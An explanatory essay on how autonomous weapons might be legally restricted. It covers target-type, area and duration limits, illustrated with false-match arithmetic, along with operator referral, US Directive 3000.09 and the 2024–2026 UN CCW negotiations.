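An army might borrow a civilian bus for a morning to move soldiers. An autonomous weapon launched at ten o'clock to find the bus might strike it at noon, when it is back on its usual route and full of ordinary passengers. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses a bus like this to argue that states should restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Unlike the bus, a tank will probably still be a military objective two hours after launch.

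This stability matters because the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will strike. In the ICRC's view, that person has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Objects that are military by nature also tend to be easier for sensors to tell apart from civilian ones. For example, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of one type of enemy submarine.

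According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons this way, against missiles, radars and warships. They generally use them where there are no civilians, and an operator can nearly always intervene. Mines are the main exception.

Restricting the type of target limits what a commander may aim at (H), but not what sets the weapon off (M). A commander could intend to hit only armoured vehicles and still launch a weapon that responds to any hot engine. According to the ICRC's legal analysis, activating a weapon meant for troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if users can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. So is activating it without knowing what else could trigger it. On this view, a commander who activates a weapon without knowing what M contains can break the law even if the weapon happens to hit only tanks.

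The category also fits some cases poorly. The launcher in the museum yard is a weapon by design but not a military objective. A pickup with a machine gun in the back is partly a weapon and partly a civilian vehicle in military use. The restriction also has a military disadvantage, because it would bar autonomous weapons from attacking an enemy who runs a command post from a house, though a person could still aim a weapon at that house.

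### One target profile in two places

Limits on area and time work by reducing the number of unintended objects that a weapon meets. Suppose a target profile matches 90% of enemy armoured vehicles and 2% of civilian vehicles. With E enemy and C civilian vehicles in the area, the expected civilian share of the matches is roughly

0.02C / (0.9E + 0.02C)

The table applies this to a remote valley and a town. The last row assumes that the weapon can strike three times and picks among its matches at random.

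| | Valley | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy armoured vehicles | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 10 | 2,000 |
| Enemy vehicles matched | 18 | 18 |
| Civilian vehicles matched | 0.2 | 40 |
| Civilian share of matches | 1% | 69% |
| Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | 0.03 | 2.1 |

The weapon is identical in both places and has a false-match rate of 2% in each. A commander who uses it only in the valley cuts the civilian share from 69% to 1% without changing the software. Limiting the number of strikes also reduces the harm but does not change the civilian share.

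Duration has a similar effect. On a road that carries 60 civilian vehicles an hour, a weapon that is active for ten minutes meets 10 of them, and the chance that at least one matches is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Over six hours it encounters 360, and the chance rises above 99.9%. A short active period also leaves less time for the area to change. If families fleeing the town drove 300 cars into the valley, civilian vehicles would make up about a quarter of the matches there.

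These calculations apply the 2% equally to all civilian vehicles. That may be roughly right for recognition errors, such as those from glare or dust, but a category mismatch is usually concentrated in one kind of object. For example, the profile might match every tractor and no cars, and average 2% only because one civilian vehicle in 50 is a tractor. If the ten civilian vehicles in the valley were all tractors, the weapon would match all ten, and the civilian share would be 36%. So even when there are few civilian vehicles, a commander needs to know which civilian objects fit the profile and whether they are present.

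Article 36 describes a trade-off in designing a target profile. A very narrow profile may miss real targets whose sensor data don't quite fit. A cruder one catches more real targets but also more unintended objects, so it may need stricter controls on where people use the weapon.

### Asking a person about doubtful cases

A system can also return some cases to a person. In the simplest version, the designers set two thresholds. The software might treat an object that scores above 0.8 as a target, ignore one that scores below 0.4, and send anything in between to an operator.

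Referring uncertain matches to an operator helps with recognition errors. Suppose that 10 of the 40 civilian matches in the town have middling scores, and that the other 30 are tracked excavators that fit the profile perfectly. The software refers the 10 to an operator, who rejects them all, but it doesn't refer the excavators because their scores are high. Even if the operator approves every enemy vehicle, 30 of the remaining 48 matches are civilian, or about 63%. Like the "unknown" outputs of open-set detectors, referrals based on low confidence do little about cases in which the machine applies the wrong category with high confidence.

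A rule that does not depend on confidence would catch more of them. The system could refer every match within 300 metres of a house to the operator, or every match after the first half hour. But the operator may then have many matches to review. At two minutes each, the 58 matches in the town would take almost two hours. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about one minute for a single decision. An operator who sees only the camera's picture may also be unable to tell whether a bus is carrying soldiers or schoolchildren.

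Designers must also decide what the weapon does when the radio link fails, as DIU expects will happen to its drone fleets. If the weapon strikes without receiving an answer, the referral protects no one. If it waits or aborts, the referral still protects people, but an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link.

### Binding limits or existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty to make most of these limits compulsory. The treaty would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with weapons that target people directly. The ICRC thinks a target profile is unlikely to capture all the signs that a person is protected, since a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can produce much the same sensor data as one about to fire. The treaty would limit all other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale, and confine them to situations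 without civilians or civilian objects.

The ICRC's standard for understanding a weapon is demanding. Users would have to know how the sensors work, how the designers defined the target profile, and how the weapon might react to deception. The ICRC compares them to the user of a laser-guided bomb, who has to know that smoke can interfere with the laser.

Article 36 builds similar rules around the target profile. In its 2019 paper, it proposed banning systems that target people, systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force, and systems whose conditions people cannot effectively understand. Users of other systems would have a legal duty to understand them and to control when, where and for how long they operate. A ban on unintelligible profiles would bear directly on category mismatch, because a commander cannot compare H with M if nobody can say what M contains. But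 a profile can be easy to understand and still be the wrong one, as with a mine that responds to 10 kilograms.

According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding instruments because they think the law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons and is sufficient. The United States also argues that autonomy can make attacks more discriminating. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, it listed possible benefits such as munitions that deactivate themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, and automated targeting that hits the intended object more accurately than older weapons.

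Russia has made a similar case. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate says that Russia sees no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that the weapons have big humanitarian advantages. Russia also wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control.

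The argument about discrimination is strongest for weapons like the Harpy, which homes in on air-defence radars and may well do less damage to nearby houses than a barrage of shells would. It doesn't extend to targets like the borrowed bus, because if a weapon selects the wrong bus, greater accuracy only makes it more likely to hit that bus. The two sides can agree about the radar, which the ICRC would still allow as a target.

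### Whether observable signs can stand in for a legal category

No sensor detects "military objective" as such, but a commander may be able to find a good substitute for a particular place and time. If all merchant ships have left a stretch of sea, for example, a certain hull length and radar type might identify all the enemy's warships there and nothing else. The substitute would still differ from the legal category in general, but both would cover the same objects among those the weapon could encounter.

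The parties disagree about how often such substitutes exist, and whether a commander can know that one is good enough. The ICRC thinks the legal definitions "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It accepts generalised profiles for objects that are military by nature, because their status is less likely to depend on circumstances. It thinks the circumstances relevant to a bus, a hotel or a bridge can vary without limit.

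A defender of wider use could reply that circumstances vary much less inside a fenced military zone, where every bus might be carrying troops. People can check this by watching the gate and looking at a sample of the buses, but the check holds only while the zone stays closed. If the army lets a relief convoy through the next day, the same profile covers civilian vehicles again.

A related dispute is about when people must finish checking a target. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. Sari, the legal scholar who divides verification into four elements, argues that operator and system share verification and that it is not complete at activation. For example, people might establish before activation that a certain type of launcher is a military objective in that setting, and the system might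 confirm just before impact that the object ahead is such a launcher.

Sari's account fits weapons that keep sensing until they strike, and a late check can catch changes that nobody could have foreseen at launch. However, the system can only check whether an object belongs to M. If people were wrong to think that everything in M was a lawful target in that area, the last check won't catch their mistake. A weapon looking for covered lorries will correctly identify the relief agency's covered lorry as a match. How useful the system's check is therefore depends on how well people matched the profile to the setting beforehand, and the ICRC's limits are also meant to make that matching easier.

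### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, relies mainly on design, testing and review. The 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and it bans no type of target outright.

The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. The tests should give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated and complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot complete an engagement within those limits, it has to stop or get further input from the operator. The directive thus includes limits on time and area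 and a form of referral, but the people who design and use each weapon set the specific limits.

The directive still requires a readily understandable interface, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires the armed services to train operators and commanders in what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exemptions include weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, provided they engage objects and not people. US policy therefore treats the type of target as a reason for more or less caution.

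The directive's definition of an unintended engagement covers force that damages people or objects the human operators did not intend to target, so the standard is H and not the designers' specification. A weapon that strikes an excavator because its profile includes excavators would cause an unintended engagement even though nothing malfunctioned. A test that only compares the weapon with its specification could miss this, so testers would also need probes that show which objects the commander means.

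### The UN talks

States discuss these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair revised during the talks.

The *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December 2025, included most of the measures described above. It said that states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, keep each weapon within a defined perimeter, and restrict it to "military objects". The ICRC cites this paragraph of the text as an earlier version of the limit to objectives that are military by nature, but its wording is looser. Additional Protocol I does not define "military objects", and the term might well cover a bus full of soldiers.

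Under the December text, states should also use realistic testing, guidance and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The text called for understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias.

The UN's disarmament office lists further versions that the chair circulated in 2026: a rolling text of 5 June and draft reports of 7 July and 3 September (UNODA, 2026). The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but objected that it no longer included the limit to objectives that are military by nature, and proposed a sentence to restore it.

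The wording on understanding became weaker in September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair explains that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new draft would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". This change matters for category mismatch because a system can be understandable without its commander understanding it. For example, a commander who never asked what "civilian object" meant for the drones could still have found out that it meant a layer of protected sites.

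The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the report for dropping the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. A duty to make target selection explainable might have led developers to write down what each profile covers. The group's report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

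The chair also clarified which weapons the report's description of autonomous weapons covers. The report distinguishes a specific group of targets that the attack's planners have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. This distinction helps because in the first case people have already applied the category "enemy". However, the machine still has to recognise which vehicles belong to the formation, and a civilian lorry could join the column.

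On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference agreed to start work on an international instrument, to be ready by 2028. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they accepted "develop" instead, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

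The conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The experts can recommend a legal form, including a binding protocol, and they could still restore the limit to targets that are military by nature. Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties could block either step.
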